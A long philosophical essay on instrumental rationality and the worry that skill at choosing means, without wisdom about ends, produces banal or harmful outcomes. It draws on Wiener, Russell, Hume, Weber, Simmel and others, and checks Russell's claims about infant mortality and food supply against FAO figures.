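# Instrumental rationality and the worry that knowledge without wisdom yields banal outcomes

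## The worry and its terms

Instrumental rationality is skill at choosing and carrying out effective means to ends one already has. A traveller who wants to be in Rome by Friday and picks the right train shows it, whether or not the trip was worth making. Since at least the 1920s, scientists and philosophers have worried that if this skill grows faster than judgement about what to use it for, powerful technology will bring results that are shallow, dangerous, or both.

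Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who coined the term cybernetics, gave a well-known statement of the worry in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954). He described a prominent American engineer who bought an expensive player-piano. Within a week or two it became clear that the engineer had no particular interest in the music. He cared about the mechanism, which he valued as a display of some inventor's skill at overcoming the difficulties of producing music. Wiener thought this a fine attitude in a second-year high-school student, but left readers to decide how fine it was in a man who helped to shape the country's cultural future.

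The story illustrates a contrast between "know-how" and "know-what". Wiener complained that American newspapers had made much of the nation's know-how ever since the atomic bomb. Know-what is the quality by which people decide what their purposes should be, and he thought Americans had very little of it.

Wiener's complaint is a little unfair to the engineer, who wanted to enjoy a mechanism, bought one and enjoyed it. He did nothing wrong by the standard of instrumental rationality. The complaint works only if music is a better thing to want from a piano than clever machinery, and Wiener relied on his readers to agree with that rather than arguing for it. Anyone who calls an outcome banal needs some standard of this kind for judging ends, and success at getting what one wants does not obviously provide it.

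### Means, ends and measures

A means is anything people do or use for the sake of something else. A final end is something they pursue for its own sake. The same activity can be both, as when a pianist plays for the fee and for love of the music. Most people who buy a player-piano treat its mechanism as a means to hearing tunes, but Wiener's engineer had come to treat it as an end in itself.

Optimisation is searching among options for the one that scores highest on a stated objective. A route planner, for example, looks for the route with the shortest travel time. Optimisation is the most explicit form of instrumental rationality. Unlike ordinary good sense, it requires somebody to first write the end down in a form that allows scoring. Much of what people care about is hard to write down this way, so they often optimise a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something harder to measure. Kilocalories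 per head, for example, is a proxy for being well fed.

Wisdom here means good judgement about which ends to pursue, how much each matters and when to stop, though psychologists have more detailed accounts. The definition includes stopping because a search for the highest score has no point that counts as enough unless someone sets one.

### Russell on knowledge and wisdom

The British philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote about this worry for decades. In *The Scientific Outlook* (1931), he defined wisdom as "a right conception of the ends of life" and argued that the new power of science would help people to the extent that they were wise and harm them to the extent that they were foolish. He was gloomier in *The Impact of Science on Society* (1952), where he described a race between human skill in achieving ends and human folly in choosing them, and suggested that ignorance and incompetence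 had kept the species alive so far.

He gave a fuller account in the essay *Knowledge and Wisdom*, included in *Portraits from Memory* (1956). He ranked a sense of proportion first among the elements of wisdom, meaning the ability to consider all the important factors in a problem and give each its due weight. Specialised knowledge makes this harder. A medical researcher whose work absorbs all his energy has no time to consider what his discoveries will do outside medicine, and a physicist who studies the atom out of pure curiosity may end up arming "powerful lunatics".

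Russell did not think breadth of knowledge was enough for wisdom. Hegel's philosophy of history ran from the earliest times into an indefinite future, yet its chief lesson, in Russell's unkind summary, was that Germany had been the most important nation since the year 400. Russell thought wisdom also requires an awareness of the ends of human life, and feelings as wide as one's knowledge. He described its essence as escape from "the tyranny of the here and the now", through which people gradually become more impartial, though nobody becomes completely so.

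Russell's ingredients of wisdom are less alike than they seem in his essay. Noticing all the important factors is largely a matter of competence, because a planner who forgets a side effect he would have minded has chosen his means badly by his own standards. Russell also counted as unwise the men who devoted their lives to looking for the elixir of life. He thought their goal was noble but unattainable, so their failure was one of know-how. Part of what he called wisdom is therefore ordinary instrumental rationality done thoroughly, and more knowledge could improve that part. Giving each factor its "due weight" is different, because it depends on a view about what is important.

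The essay ends with the claim people most often take from it, that every increase in knowledge and skill enlarges our capacity to realise our purposes, and therefore our capacity for evil if our purposes are unwise. This is hard to fault, at least for skills with many uses. But the same increase also enlarges our capacity for good if our purposes are wise, so the alarm comes from a further belief that our purposes are often unwise.

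### The infants and the food supply

Russell gave one example that readers can check against official figures. He wrote that modern medicine had enormously lowered the infant death rate in Asia and Africa as well as in Europe and America. This, he said, had the "entirely unintended result" of making food short and lowering the standard of life in the most populous parts of the world.

When he wrote, the figures seemed to support him. In *The State of Food and Agriculture 1953* (1953), the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO) reported that production per head in the Far East, home to nearly half of humanity, was still 15 to 20 percent below a pre-war level that had itself been insufficient. Its director-general expected population growth to speed up as better medical services lengthened lives. In its *Third World Food Survey* (1963), FAO estimated that 39 percent of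 people had lived in areas with fewer than 2,200 kilocalories per head a day before the war, and 59 percent after it.

The cause of the shortage is less clear. Total production in the Far East had barely returned to its pre-war level while the population had grown, so population growth did reduce the amount of food per head. But output was flat at a time when most countries were still repairing war damage, and the timing does not fit Russell's account. FAO estimates that the population of the less developed regions grew by 1.3 percent a year from 1938 to 1950, and by 2.2 percent a year in the 1950s, after the control of epidemics had cut death rates. Food per head fell before this acceleration, and by 1957–59, in the middle of it, calories per head in those regions had generally regained the pre-war level. If saving infants had been the main cause of the scarcity, food per head should have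 fallen during the acceleration instead.

Later declines in infant mortality contradicted him much more strongly. In the early 1950s, more than 150 of every 1,000 infants died before their first birthday, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Profile* (1998); by 1998 the figure was 58. The United Nations Population Division put Asia's rate at 145 in 1950–55 and 41 in 2005–10. The World Economic Forum (2022) reported in *This is how Africa is reducing its child mortality rate* that Africa's rate fell from 183 in 1955 to 47 in 2020.

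Over the same decades, the food supply grew faster than the population. In *The State of Food and Agriculture 2000*, FAO compared a world of 2.5 billion people in 1950, with fewer than 2,450 kilocalories each per day, to one of over 6 billion with about 2,700. It credited machinery, fertiliser, high-yielding crop varieties and an increase in irrigated land from about 80 million to 270 million hectares. The latest figures, in FAO's *Food balance sheets 2010–2023*, give an average of 3,016 kilocalories for the world and 2,991 for Asia. These figures measure food available, not food eaten, and FAO has changed its method since 1950, so the comparison is rough, but the supply per person has clearly risen.

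The averages hide a lot. Africa's food supply, at 2,556 kilocalories in 2023, had hardly changed since 2010. An estimated 645 million people went hungry in 2025, according to the UN World Food Programme's *The State of Food Security and Nutrition in the World 2026* (2026). FAO acknowledged in 2000 that the farming revolution had hurt the poorest farmers, as falling prices pushed them into extreme poverty. The best-equipped farmers produced about 30 times as much per worker as those with hand tools in 1950, and about 500 times as much by the end of the century. Still, little of this supports the idea that saving infants leaves less food for everyone else. Sub-Saharan Africa has the lowest food supply of any region, and *Levels and trends in child mortality* (2026), by the UN group that estimates child deaths (UN IGME), shows that it and Southern Asia bear the heaviest burden of those deaths.

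Russell's complaint was that the medical researcher had not looked beyond medicine. A researcher who had done so in 1953, with the best figures available, would have seen less food per head and faster population growth coming, and might reasonably have counted hunger among the harms of saving children. He would have been right about the population but probably wrong about the hunger, because most of the crops and irrigation works that prevented much of it did not exist yet. Looking beyond one's field is good advice, but it does not make forecasts accurate, and an unintended effect can be temporary or somebody else's to fix. The ends that inventors foresee and the side effects that their critics foresee are therefore both poor guides to what a technology will do.

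The example is also an odd one for Russell's purpose. The doctors' know-what was sound, since they wanted fewer infants to die and reflection would not have changed that aim. The world lacked food, and more know-how supplied much of it. His atomic example works better, because whoever controls the weapon can use it for their own ends and no later invention has removed the danger.

### The worry in four steps

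Put as an argument, the worry runs like this:

1. Skill at finding means does not choose ends.
2. Technology amplifies whatever end its users set.
3. Ends that people set without reflection tend to be simple, measurable or inherited.
4. So the outcomes will be shallow or harmful.

A critic can reject any of these claims. The first, usually traced to David Hume, is most plausible if we think of ends as fixed tastes, but one of Russell's own examples makes it less so. Mr A and Mr B hate each other, and each has a list of the other's vices. A go-between tells each man that the other has exactly the same complaints. At first this makes things worse, but in time both may see that the other is no more wicked than most people and that their enmity harms them both. If so, they have given up an end partly because they learned some facts. Russell also thought that wisdom could to some degree be taught,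 with a larger intellectual element than moral instruction usually has, so he cannot have believed that knowledge never affects ends.

The word "whatever" is the doubtful part of the claim about amplification. Wiener held that the machine's danger to society comes from what people make of it. He was considering a proposal by a Dominican friar, Père Dubarle, for a machine that would predict public behaviour and help to govern. He thought the real risk was that some group would use it to tighten its control over everyone else. Wiener's view fits general-purpose tools, but it fits an incubator for premature babies badly, because an incubator has few other uses.

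The third claim is an empirical generalisation about people and institutions, and Wiener and Russell supported it with little more than anecdote. It is plausible, because measurable goals are easier to agree on and report progress against, and few people re-examine the aims they grew up with. But "inherited" covers both prejudice and aims that have survived much criticism.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. Lowering infant mortality is a simple, countable and widely inherited goal, and pursuing it hard has been among the best uses people have made of technology. The argument must also assume that such goals are usually poor, or become poor when pursued hard, and that nobody corrects them in time.

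The biologist J. B. S. Haldane rejected the last of these in a debate with Russell in the 1920s. *Daedalus and Icarus Revisited*, an article in The New Atlantis, recounts that Haldane believed morality must and would adapt to new material conditions by developing new ideals. Russell doubted that human beings had enough "kindliness" to use such power well. Much of the disagreement is about how quickly morality can adapt. New ideals may well develop, but a society may not survive its mistakes with some technologies long enough to learn from them.

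### Banality and harm

A banal outcome is one that meets the stated goal but has little worth. Such outcomes arise in two ways, which call for different remedies.

The goal may have been trivial to begin with. Wiener's engineer is the mild case of this, if one accepts Wiener's view of him. He made no measurement errors and got what he wanted, so he needed a different goal rather than better instruments or a more careful specification.

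The original goal may also have been a broad one that somebody reduced to a narrow one. In 1963, FAO estimated that at least 20 percent of people in the less developed areas were undernourished, meaning short of calories. It also judged that some 60 percent of households there probably had diets of inadequate nutritional quality, because too much of their energy came from cereals, starchy roots and sugar. A government that set out to nourish its people, but adopted calories as the target and closed the gap with cheap starch, would report success while leaving most of the malnutrition in place. Its original goal was sound, so the remedy is to return to that goal and judge diets by how well they nourish people.

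Banality is different from harm. Wiener retold W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a father wishes for a sum of money and receives it as consolation for his son's death at the factory. He gets exactly what he asked for but loses his son, whom he valued far more and had not thought to mention. That outcome is harmful but not banal. An outcome can also be banal without harming anyone, as when a player-piano plays and nobody listens.

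The two overlap, as the malnourished households show, but evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other. Physicists put terrible weapons in reach of unwise rulers, but this does not show that technology makes a culture shallow, and a shallow culture need not be dangerous. Wiener moved from the atomic bomb to the player-piano within a few sentences, without arguing for a connection between them.

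## Can reason choose ends, or only means?

Many philosophers have claimed that people only ever reason in the service of something they already want. On this view, called instrumentalism, no reasoning of any kind could settle whether a traveller should go to Rome. This is a much stronger claim than that a railway timetable cannot settle it, which few people would dispute. Most instrumentalists trace their view to the Scottish philosopher David Hume.

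### Hume's argument

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume set out to prove that reason alone never moves anyone to act. He recognised two kinds of reasoning. The first is demonstration, such as arithmetic, which a merchant applies to his accounts only because he wants to know what sum will settle them. The second is reasoning from experience about causes and effects. Learning that one thing causes another doesn't move people unless they already care about one of the two. Someone who learns that a tooth is rotting will go to the dentist if they dread toothache, but could stay at home if they are indifferent to pain.

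If reasoning cannot motivate action by itself, Hume continued, it cannot oppose a desire either. He therefore called reason "the slave of the passions", where passions include desires as well as emotions. He held that two passions are in conflict when people describe a struggle between reason and passion. People mistake some desires, such as benevolence and kindness to children, for reasoning because these desires are "calm" and, like reasoning, cause little disturbance in the mind.

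Hume also argued that a passion cannot be contrary to reason because it cannot be true or false. Only something that represents the world can misrepresent it, and a passion, unlike a belief, is an "original existence" that represents nothing. Being angry no more describes the world than being thirsty or over five feet tall does. When we call a desire unreasonable, we are speaking loosely about a false belief that accompanies it, either that something exists or that our chosen means will work. Hume concluded that it is not contrary to reason for a man to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger.

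Hume's comparison of anger to being tall is the weakest part of his argument, because anger is usually at somebody and about something, while being tall is not about anything. Hume could reply that only the belief "he insulted me" represents anything, and that the anger is a bare feeling added to it, though it is hard to say what would be left of anger without the belief. He also relied on a narrow definition of reason as the discovery of truth and falsehood. Anyone who thinks that actions can be reasonable or unreasonable in their own right will reject the argument because of that definition.

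Hume's view still leaves a lot of room for facts to change what people want. He wrote that he might long for a fruit because he thought it delicious, but would stop longing for it once someone convinced him he was mistaken. Russell's story of Mr A and Mr B, who gave up their enmity after learning that neither was unusually wicked, fits this description well, so it is not a counterexample to Hume.

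### Was Hume an instrumentalist?

Instrumentalists usually hold that people ought to take effective means to their ends and that reason requires nothing more. It is doubtful that Hume thought reason requires even this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes a reading, defended by Jean Hampton, Elijah Millgram and Christine Korsgaard, on which he was a sceptic about practical reason altogether. If only beliefs can be unreasonable, a man who ignores the means to his own ends is not unreasonable. Hume did write that preferring one's "own acknowledg'd lesser good" to one's greater good is not contrary to reason.

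Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, doubts Korsgaard's claim that Hume judged what people most want by whatever they do, because Hume plainly thought that people sometimes choose means that don't achieve their ends. But Hubin also remarks that, as philosophers now use the word, "Hume seems not to be a Humean".

Full scepticism is hard to accept. The philosopher John Broome imagines a man who knows that his hotel is on fire and that the window is the only way out. He intends to live, yet he sits on the windowsill singing happily until the fire kills him. He has no false beliefs, so a sceptic must say either that this could never happen or that it would not be irrational. Most people would call it clearly irrational. If they are right, there is at least one standard for action besides having true beliefs, and instrumentalists have to explain why there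 are no others.

### Simon and the hospital

Herbert Simon, the American social scientist who won a Nobel prize in economics for his work on decision-making in organisations, gave a well-known modern statement of the view in *Reason in Human Affairs* (1983). Smus's *Reason in Human Affairs by Herbert Simon* quotes Simon's line that reason is "wholly instrumental" and can at best tell us how to get where we are going.

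Simon illustrated this with an exercise he admitted was outrageous, reproduced in IWP Books' *An Exercise for Sharpening One's Thinking* (2022). He asked readers to read *Mein Kampf* as though preparing for a debate. Many of Hitler's factual claims are false, but anyone who accepted them would find much of the Nazi programme consistent with the goal of German welfare. Simon thought that the false claims could not account for the outrage readers feel. Hitler also drew a sharp line between "we" and "they", and held that anything done to "them" was justified if it helped "us". Simon saw no obvious way for better facts or logic to settle where such a line should go. He concluded that the main protection against Nazism had been contrary factual beliefs and values, not reason.

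By Simon's own account, though, Hitler based the line between his own group and others partly on false claims about race, and his rhetoric left readers unable to apply the rules of evidence. Better reasoning would have helped with both. Simon's argument is stronger for a reader who accepted every relevant fact and still did not care what happened to people outside his own group.

The standard theory of rational choice makes the same division explicit. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. If an action could lead to outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its expected utility is

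EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

and a rational agent picks the action with the highest total.

Suppose a hospital can afford only one of two plans. Plan A will certainly treat 100 mild cases. Plan B has a 0.8 probability of treating 10 grave cases and otherwise treats nobody. If utility is the number of patients treated, A scores 100 and B scores 0.8 × 10 = 8. If a grave case counts 20 times as much as a mild one, A still scores 100 but B scores 0.8 × 10 × 20 = 160. Both calculations are correct, but they favor different plans because they give grave cases different weights.

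The two plans tie when a grave case counts as much as 12.5 mild ones. More facts can change the decision only for some weights. If a grave case counts as much as 20 mild ones, the board should switch to A if B's chance of success turns out to be below 0.5. If it counts as much as fewer than 10, A is better even if B is certain to work.

A real hospital board would choose a weight by asking how much each condition hurts, whether the mild cases get worse without treatment, and what it decided last year. This looks very much like reasoning about ends. An instrumentalist would reply that each question matters only because of something else the board already cares about, such as pain or fairness. The objections below are meant to show that this reply is wrong or incomplete.

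### Do means need reasons for ends?

In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, first published in 1997, Korsgaard (2008) argues that we can be required to take the means to our ends only if some ends are themselves required. Hampton and Robert Nozick also argued that rationality must involve more than fitting means to ends.

A traveller has a reason to buy a ticket because he has a reason to go to Rome, perhaps because his sister lives there. Each reason depends on his having a reason to pursue some further end. The final end serves no further end, so unless something else gives him a reason to pursue it, he has no reason to buy the ticket.

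One response is that adopting an end creates a reason to pursue it. Philosophers call this "bootstrapping", and Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, report that most of them find it implausible. If it were true, a ruler who decided to stay in power, and believed that this required killing his rival, would give himself a reason to kill. Many philosophers instead hold that rationality requires only that his attitudes fit together. He must intend the killing, give up on staying in power, or stop believing the killing is necessary. This explains what is wrong with the man in the burning hotel, but it doesn't help the ruler choose his ends, because he can satisfy the requirement by either murder or abdication.

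Hubin thinks Korsgaard and other critics misunderstand instrumentalism. They treat it as a theory of how reasons pass from ends to means, then object that it does not explain where those reasons come from. According to Hubin, an agent's reasons rest on her desires and values, which do not need reasons of their own. The chain of reasons has to stop somewhere, and he sees no problem with it stopping at something she simply wants.

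Hampton raised a different difficulty, which is that instrumentalism itself relies on an objective norm. Many people are drawn to instrumentalism because they see no place for objective values in a scientific picture of the world, but "take the means to your ends" is supposed to bind people whether or not they feel like obeying it. In *Against All Reason?*, Stephen Finlay doubts that any such norm exists. He argues that a real norm must be one that we can reasonably expect people to follow and that they could also violate, and he finds no version that meets both conditions. His position is consistent, but anyone who accepts it can no longer say that the man on the windowsill is breaking a rule of reason.

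Hubin's answer is reasonable, and Korsgaard's argument does not refute it. But it commits him to a substantive claim about ends, namely that wanting something is enough to give a person reason to pursue it. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war and who has the button in front of him. On the desire-based view, he ought to press it. Some philosophers accept that conclusion, but the view is hardly a neutral starting point that everyone must accept before arguing about values.

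### Making vague ends specific

Other critics think instrumentalists misdescribe how people deliberate. Sylvan notes in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* that Aurel Kolnai held that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends, since working out what causes what is theoretical reasoning. David Wiggins, in his work on Aristotle, pointed out that people usually start from something vague, such as wanting an interesting holiday or a satisfying profession. The difficult part is deciding what would count as one, which comes before working out how to get it.

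Henry Richardson developed this idea into a theory of how people reason about final ends. Sylvan borrows a case from him in which a diner wants something light and vegetarian, sees that only one salad qualifies, decides that it would be very nice and orders it. On that occasion, eating something light and vegetarian consists of eating the salad, so the salad is not a means to it in the way that a ticket is a means to reaching Rome. The diner now wants the salad for its own sake.

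An instrumentalist can call the salad a "constitutive" means, just as playing one bar is part of playing a sonata, or say that reading the menu produced a new desire for it without any reasoning. I doubt the label matters as much as whether people can specify an end wrongly by some standard other than their other desires. Sometimes they can. A government that sets out to nourish its people and then settles on a calorie target has misunderstood what nourishment is, and a nutritionist could point this out without knowing what else the ministers want. What counts as "an interesting holiday", though, depends mostly on the traveller's own tastes.

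Edward Banfield's *Ends and Means in Planning* distinguishes the active part of an end, which a planner is trying to bring about, from the contextual part, which he already has and cannot sacrifice without loss. His example is a man who burned down his house to get the rats out of the cellar. An instrumentalist can rightly say that the man failed by his own standards, since he presumably wanted a house, but avoiding that failure required thinking about what he wanted as well as about rats. Anyone who is good at choosing means in ordinary life does a fair amount of this, so the first step of the worry separates skill in choosing means from skill in thinking about ends too sharply. Such thinking would also prevent many banal outcomes, because a broad goal usually becomes a narrow one when somebody has to say what it means in practice.

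### Learning what to want

Millgram attacked instrumentalism in his Harvard dissertation, *Instrumental and Non-Instrumental Practical Reasoning* (1991), and later argued that people learn from experience what is worth wanting, much as they learn other things. For example, a lawyer joins a famous firm for the prestige. After two years the prestige bores her, but she is absorbed in training the junior staff, which she had expected to hate. She concludes that teaching matters more to her than status and looks for a different kind of job.

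Hume's example of the fruit suggests one reply. Perhaps the lawyer wanted a satisfying life all along and corrected a false belief about what would provide it. This explains many cases. But if every change of heart is a discovery about how to be satisfied, the desire for satisfaction is too general to explain much about what anybody chooses.

The other reply is that experience caused a new desire in her without giving her any evidence for it, as a blow to the head might. This seems wrong, because she could be mistaken and could check. She might have been tired that year, or flattered by the juniors, and teaching for another year would help her find out. A process that can go wrong and be corrected deserves to be called reasoning.

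This kind of reasoning is limited, though. What the lawyer learns depends on what she is disposed to find absorbing or dull, and someone with different dispositions would learn something else from the same two years. A torturer who discovers that he loves his work has also learned from experience. Millgram gives good grounds for thinking that people can reason their way to new final ends, but not for thinking that the new ends will be better.

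### Future-Tuesday Indifference

The British philosopher Derek Parfit tried to find a preference that is irrational in itself. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he described a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he never cares about what will happen to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a much milder pain on Wednesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds the agony as much as anyone would. He has no false beliefs. He knows the pain will be just as bad and will be his, and he does not think Tuesdays are special. Hume would have to say that the man's preference is not contrary to reason. Parfit thought it obviously was, because the day of the week is no reason to care less about pain.

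An instrumentalist could condemn the preference by counting all the desires the man will have over his life, including his desperate wish on Tuesday for the pain to stop. Wallace and Kiesewetter explain why this position may be unstable. If rationality requires me to give weight to desires I do not have yet, it is unclear why it should not also require me to give weight to the desires other people have now. Simon raised the same question when he asked where to draw the boundary of "we", and he thought reason could not answer it.

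Sharon Street has defended the opposite response, that such a man need not be making any mistake. She thinks that once we imagine him in full detail, with attitudes that really are consistent, he will look very strange to us but not irrational. Intuitions about somebody so unlike any real person are certainly hard to trust. But most people also think it unreasonable to do something as familiar as putting off a small pain today when that means a much larger one next month.

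I find Parfit more convincing here, but his example is little help to critics of shallow technology. The indifferent man cannot point to anything about Tuesdays that justifies his preference, whereas Wiener's engineer could have explained at length what he admired in the player-piano. His preference for the mechanism over the music may have been a poor one, but it was not arbitrary in Parfit's sense, and neither are most ends that people call banal.

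### Thin and broad rationality

Psychologists and social scientists have their own version of this dispute. The Norwegian theorist Jon Elster distinguished a thin theory of rationality from a broad one. Mongin (1991) explains in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy* that the thin theory takes a person's preferences and available options as given, while the broad theory also covers whether the beliefs and preferences themselves are rational.

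The Canadian psychologist Keith Stanovich has often used the distinction between thin and broad rationality. Progress Focused's *A Plea for Broad Rationality* (2016), which summarises part of a book he co-wrote, describes a politician who wants to replace democracy with a dictatorship and spreads fear to win support. The politician is rational in the thin sense because his methods work. The medical article *Many faces of rationality* describes a doctor who applies the expected-utility formula without taking the patient's desires into account. For end-of-life decisions, it recommends a broader approach that reconciles the health a patient can realistically achieve with how the patient and doctor feel about the proposed treatment.

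How to assess ends is a harder question than whether they need assessing. In *Higher-order preferences and the master rationality motive* (2008), Stanovich assesses them largely by whether a person's desires are consistent with her preferences about those desires. A smoker who wants a cigarette but wishes she did not has a conflict to resolve. Resolving it takes both the ability to step back from one's goals and the motive to use that ability, and he thinks this motive is stronger in some people than in others.

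This test works well for the smoker but may not rule out the would-be dictator's goal, because he wants power and is glad that he does. Stanovich is aware of the problem. In a passage reproduced in *Stanovich on CEV*, he compares revising one's goals to repairing a boat at sea, where the sailors must stand on some planks while they replace others, and a plank they are standing on may be rotten.

Even consistency is hard to judge from behaviour alone. Economists often say that a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A is irrational, because she would pay a dollar for each swap and end up where she began, three dollars poorer. Hubin compares her with Arnold, who pays a dollar to move from the Jacuzzi to the sauna, another to go on to the swimming pool, and a third to return to the Jacuzzi. He also ends up where he began, but he has enjoyed the evening. To distinguish him from the supposedly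 irrational trader, we have to know what each of them wanted, and in practice we guess by asking what it would make sense for someone to want.

Stanovich's broad rationality is also less of a threat to instrumentalism than it first appears. Wallace and Kiesewetter note that a follower of Hume can criticise a desire for leisure that gets in the way of a career the person cares about more. A Humean can also discount desires that rest on factual mistakes, and would have to abandon the framework only to reject a desire as objectionable in itself, however well-informed and consistent the person was. In *How to Think Rationally about World Problems* (2018), Stanovich argues that people disagree about how much economic growth to give up for a cleaner environment because their values differ. He does not think that making everyone more intelligent, rational or wise would bring them to the same answer.

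### What is left of the first step

The first step of the worry is false if it means that reasoning has no influence on ends, and even Hume did not believe that. People drop ends when they learn that those ends rest on mistakes. They also trade off conflicting ends, work out what vague ones mean, and sometimes discover that they wanted the wrong thing.

Somebody can be very good at finding means and still have bad or trivial ends. This weaker claim survives all the objections and does not depend on Hume being right. Even if Korsgaard is correct that reason requires us to have certain ends, a poisoner can still be better at his job than a doctor is at hers. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, borrows the word "cleverness" from translations of Aristotle for skill in pursuing ends that the agent himself thinks are bad. Philosophers disagree about whether a clever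 poisoner is irrational or merely wicked, but he is equally dangerous either way, and that danger is enough to support the worry about powerful technology.

Hume's view makes it harder to criticize an outcome as banal. If Hume was right, Wiener could not accuse the engineer of a failure of reason. He could still appeal to the calm passions and hope that the engineer would come to care about music after hearing enough of it. But if the engineer listened attentively and still preferred the mechanism, Wiener would have no further argument.

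## How means become ends in institutions

Wiener's engineer chose his own goal, but most people work in schools, firms and government offices, where someone else set the goal long ago and they receive only a procedure. Several of the best-known social theorists of the last century thought that people most often lose sight of purposes in such institutions.

Exams are a familiar example. In *Preparing For Something That Never Happens*, an essay from the 1990s, Loy describes Japanese toddlers sitting entrance exams for the best kindergartens, which led to the best primary schools and eventually to the best universities and corporations. Employers cared which university graduates had attended, not how well they had done there, so students who had worn themselves out getting in had little reason to study once they arrived.

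A university that wants able students but cannot observe ability directly can have good reason to adopt an exam. Parents and officials want to know which schools teach well, and the pass rate is the figure they have. Teachers then drop whatever the exam leaves out, and after some years a lesson that helps nobody to pass looks like a waste of time. The exam also becomes a worse guide to ability, an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once it becomes a target. Eventually, the pupils who were best at exams become the professors and officials who run the system, and they are unlikely to suspect that it rewards the wrong qualities.

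A pupil who crams for the exam is choosing an effective means to a good job, given what employers reward. The purpose that gets lost is the university's purpose in setting the exam, which the pupil never shared. An institution can lose sight of its purpose while everyone in it remains instrumentally rational, so urging the pupils to think harder about education would not help much.

### Weber's Puritans

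The German sociologist Max Weber supplied many of the terms people still use to discuss this. In *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920, he called an action instrumentally rational if the person has weighed up which means will achieve his ends. He called it value-rational if the person does it for its own sake, out of a conscious belief in its ethical, religious or other value, whatever its chances of success. A monk who keeps a vow of silence is value-rational, and a diplomat who stays silent until the other side makes an offer is instrumentally rational. Weber noticed that an instrumentally rational action can become value-rational. People may start a rain dance to get rain and keep performing it as a duty whether or not it rains.

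Weber's most famous example follows the same pattern. Calvinists believed that God had already decided whom to save. They badly wanted to know whether they were among the chosen, and came to accept success in their work as a sign that they were. Because they also disapproved of luxury, they reinvested their profits. Later generations stopped worrying about salvation but kept working, and Weber wrote that "the Puritan wanted to work in a vocation; we must do so."

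Weber attributed the "must" to competition. In the *Protestant Ethic* (1904–05), he argued that a manufacturer who persistently defies the market's norms goes out of business, and a worker who will not adapt to them loses his job. Capitalism thus "educates and selects" the people it needs. He added that selection is only a partial explanation, since a way of life has to exist before competition can favour it.

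If this part of Weber's argument is right, wiser individuals would change little unless they also changed the rules under which they compete. A manufacturer may understand that profit is only a means, but he still has to pursue it or be replaced by someone who will.

The historical claim has held up less well. Sascha Becker and Ludger Woessmann (2009) found that Protestant counties in nineteenth-century Prussia were richer, but that higher literacy could account for most of the gap. Davide Cantoni (2015) compared 272 German cities between 1300 and 1900 and found that the Protestant ones grew no faster. But the argument about competition does not depend on that claim about the Puritans.

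Weber also distinguished formal rationality, the extent to which people can calculate their means and procedures, from substantive rationality, how good the results are by some stated standard of value. Loy illustrates the difference with the leveraged buyouts of the 1980s, in which investors bought companies largely with borrowed money. They used equations to work out how much debt a company could bear, but left out the effect on its workers and their towns, so a correct calculation could still lead to a terrible result for a town.

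### Simmel on money

Weber's colleague Georg Simmel thought money was the most perfect example of a means that becomes an end. In *The Philosophy of Money* (1900), he calls it the "absolute means". Unlike a plough, which is useful only to someone who wants to farm, money has no particular use. It can therefore serve almost any purpose, and a person can go on wanting it without ever deciding what it is for.

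Simmel thought money was less likely to become an end in itself in ancient Greece, where it mostly served consumption and so stayed close to the things people wanted it for. In an industrial economy it mainly serves production, which is far removed from anything people enjoy. He also thought the craving for money was strongest when religion and other modest satisfactions had lost their power, as in the decline of Greece and Rome and in his own day. He offered little evidence for this beyond the comparison.

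Simmel did not regard the change from means to end as simply a mistake. People who reach a goal usually find that it was a step towards another one, so every end looks like a means in retrospect. He concluded that whether something counts as a means or an end depends only on one's standpoint.

That goes too far, since a man in agony wants the pain to stop and needs no further goal. But Simmel was right that the change is not wrong in itself, and sometimes it is an improvement. John Stuart Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that people can come to love virtue for itself, as they do money, and he thought this excellent in the case of virtue. Similarly, a pianist who started playing for the fee may come to love the music. When a means becomes an end, something is lost only if the new end is worth less than the old one, and we cannot tell from psychology alone when that is so.

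Simmel also credited money with letting people join a group for one purpose and keep the rest of their lives to themselves, a benefit that critics of instrumental reason tend to leave out. A medieval association took in a member's whole life, including his religion, politics and family.

### The Frankfurt School

In *Eclipse of Reason* (1947), Max Horkheimer, who directed the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt, contrasted two ideas of reason. Objective reason, which he found in Plato and Aristotle, is an order in the world from which people can learn which ends are worth having. Subjective reason is people's ability to fit means to purposes they already have, above all self-preservation. Horkheimer believed that modern thought had abandoned objective reason for subjective reason, and that ideals such as justice and equality had lost their foundation as a result.

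One of his examples is a walk out of the city to a river bank or a mountain top. He argued that, by the subjective standard, the walk is reasonable only if it serves some other purpose, such as restoring the walker's health so that he can work again, and that someone who just wants to be by the river is wasting his time.

Hume could easily account for this walker, who wants to be by the river and has found an effective way to get there. Instrumentalists do not require every end to be useful for something else. Horkheimer confused their view with a social habit of asking what everything is for. That habit does exist, as when people have to justify an art class by its effect on mathematics scores. But a return to Plato would not necessarily end it, and people could drop it and still follow Hume.

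Believing in an objective order also doesn't protect people from getting that order wrong. Horkheimer quoted a speech from before the Civil War in which the American lawyer Charles O'Conor called slavery just and ordained by nature. He took the speech as a sign that words like "nature" and "justice" had by then become empty. But Aristotle had also defended slavery as natural, when by Horkheimer's account such words still had meaning.

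Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno circulated *Dialectic of Enlightenment* in 1944 and published it in 1947. They argued that people developed reason to free themselves from the fear of nature, but that mastering nature also required them to master themselves and each other, until control became an end in itself. Their main illustration is Odysseus sailing past the Sirens. He stops his rowers' ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast. He hears the song but cannot act on it, while the rowers can act but cannot hear it, so all of them survive by giving up something that might have made survival worthwhile.

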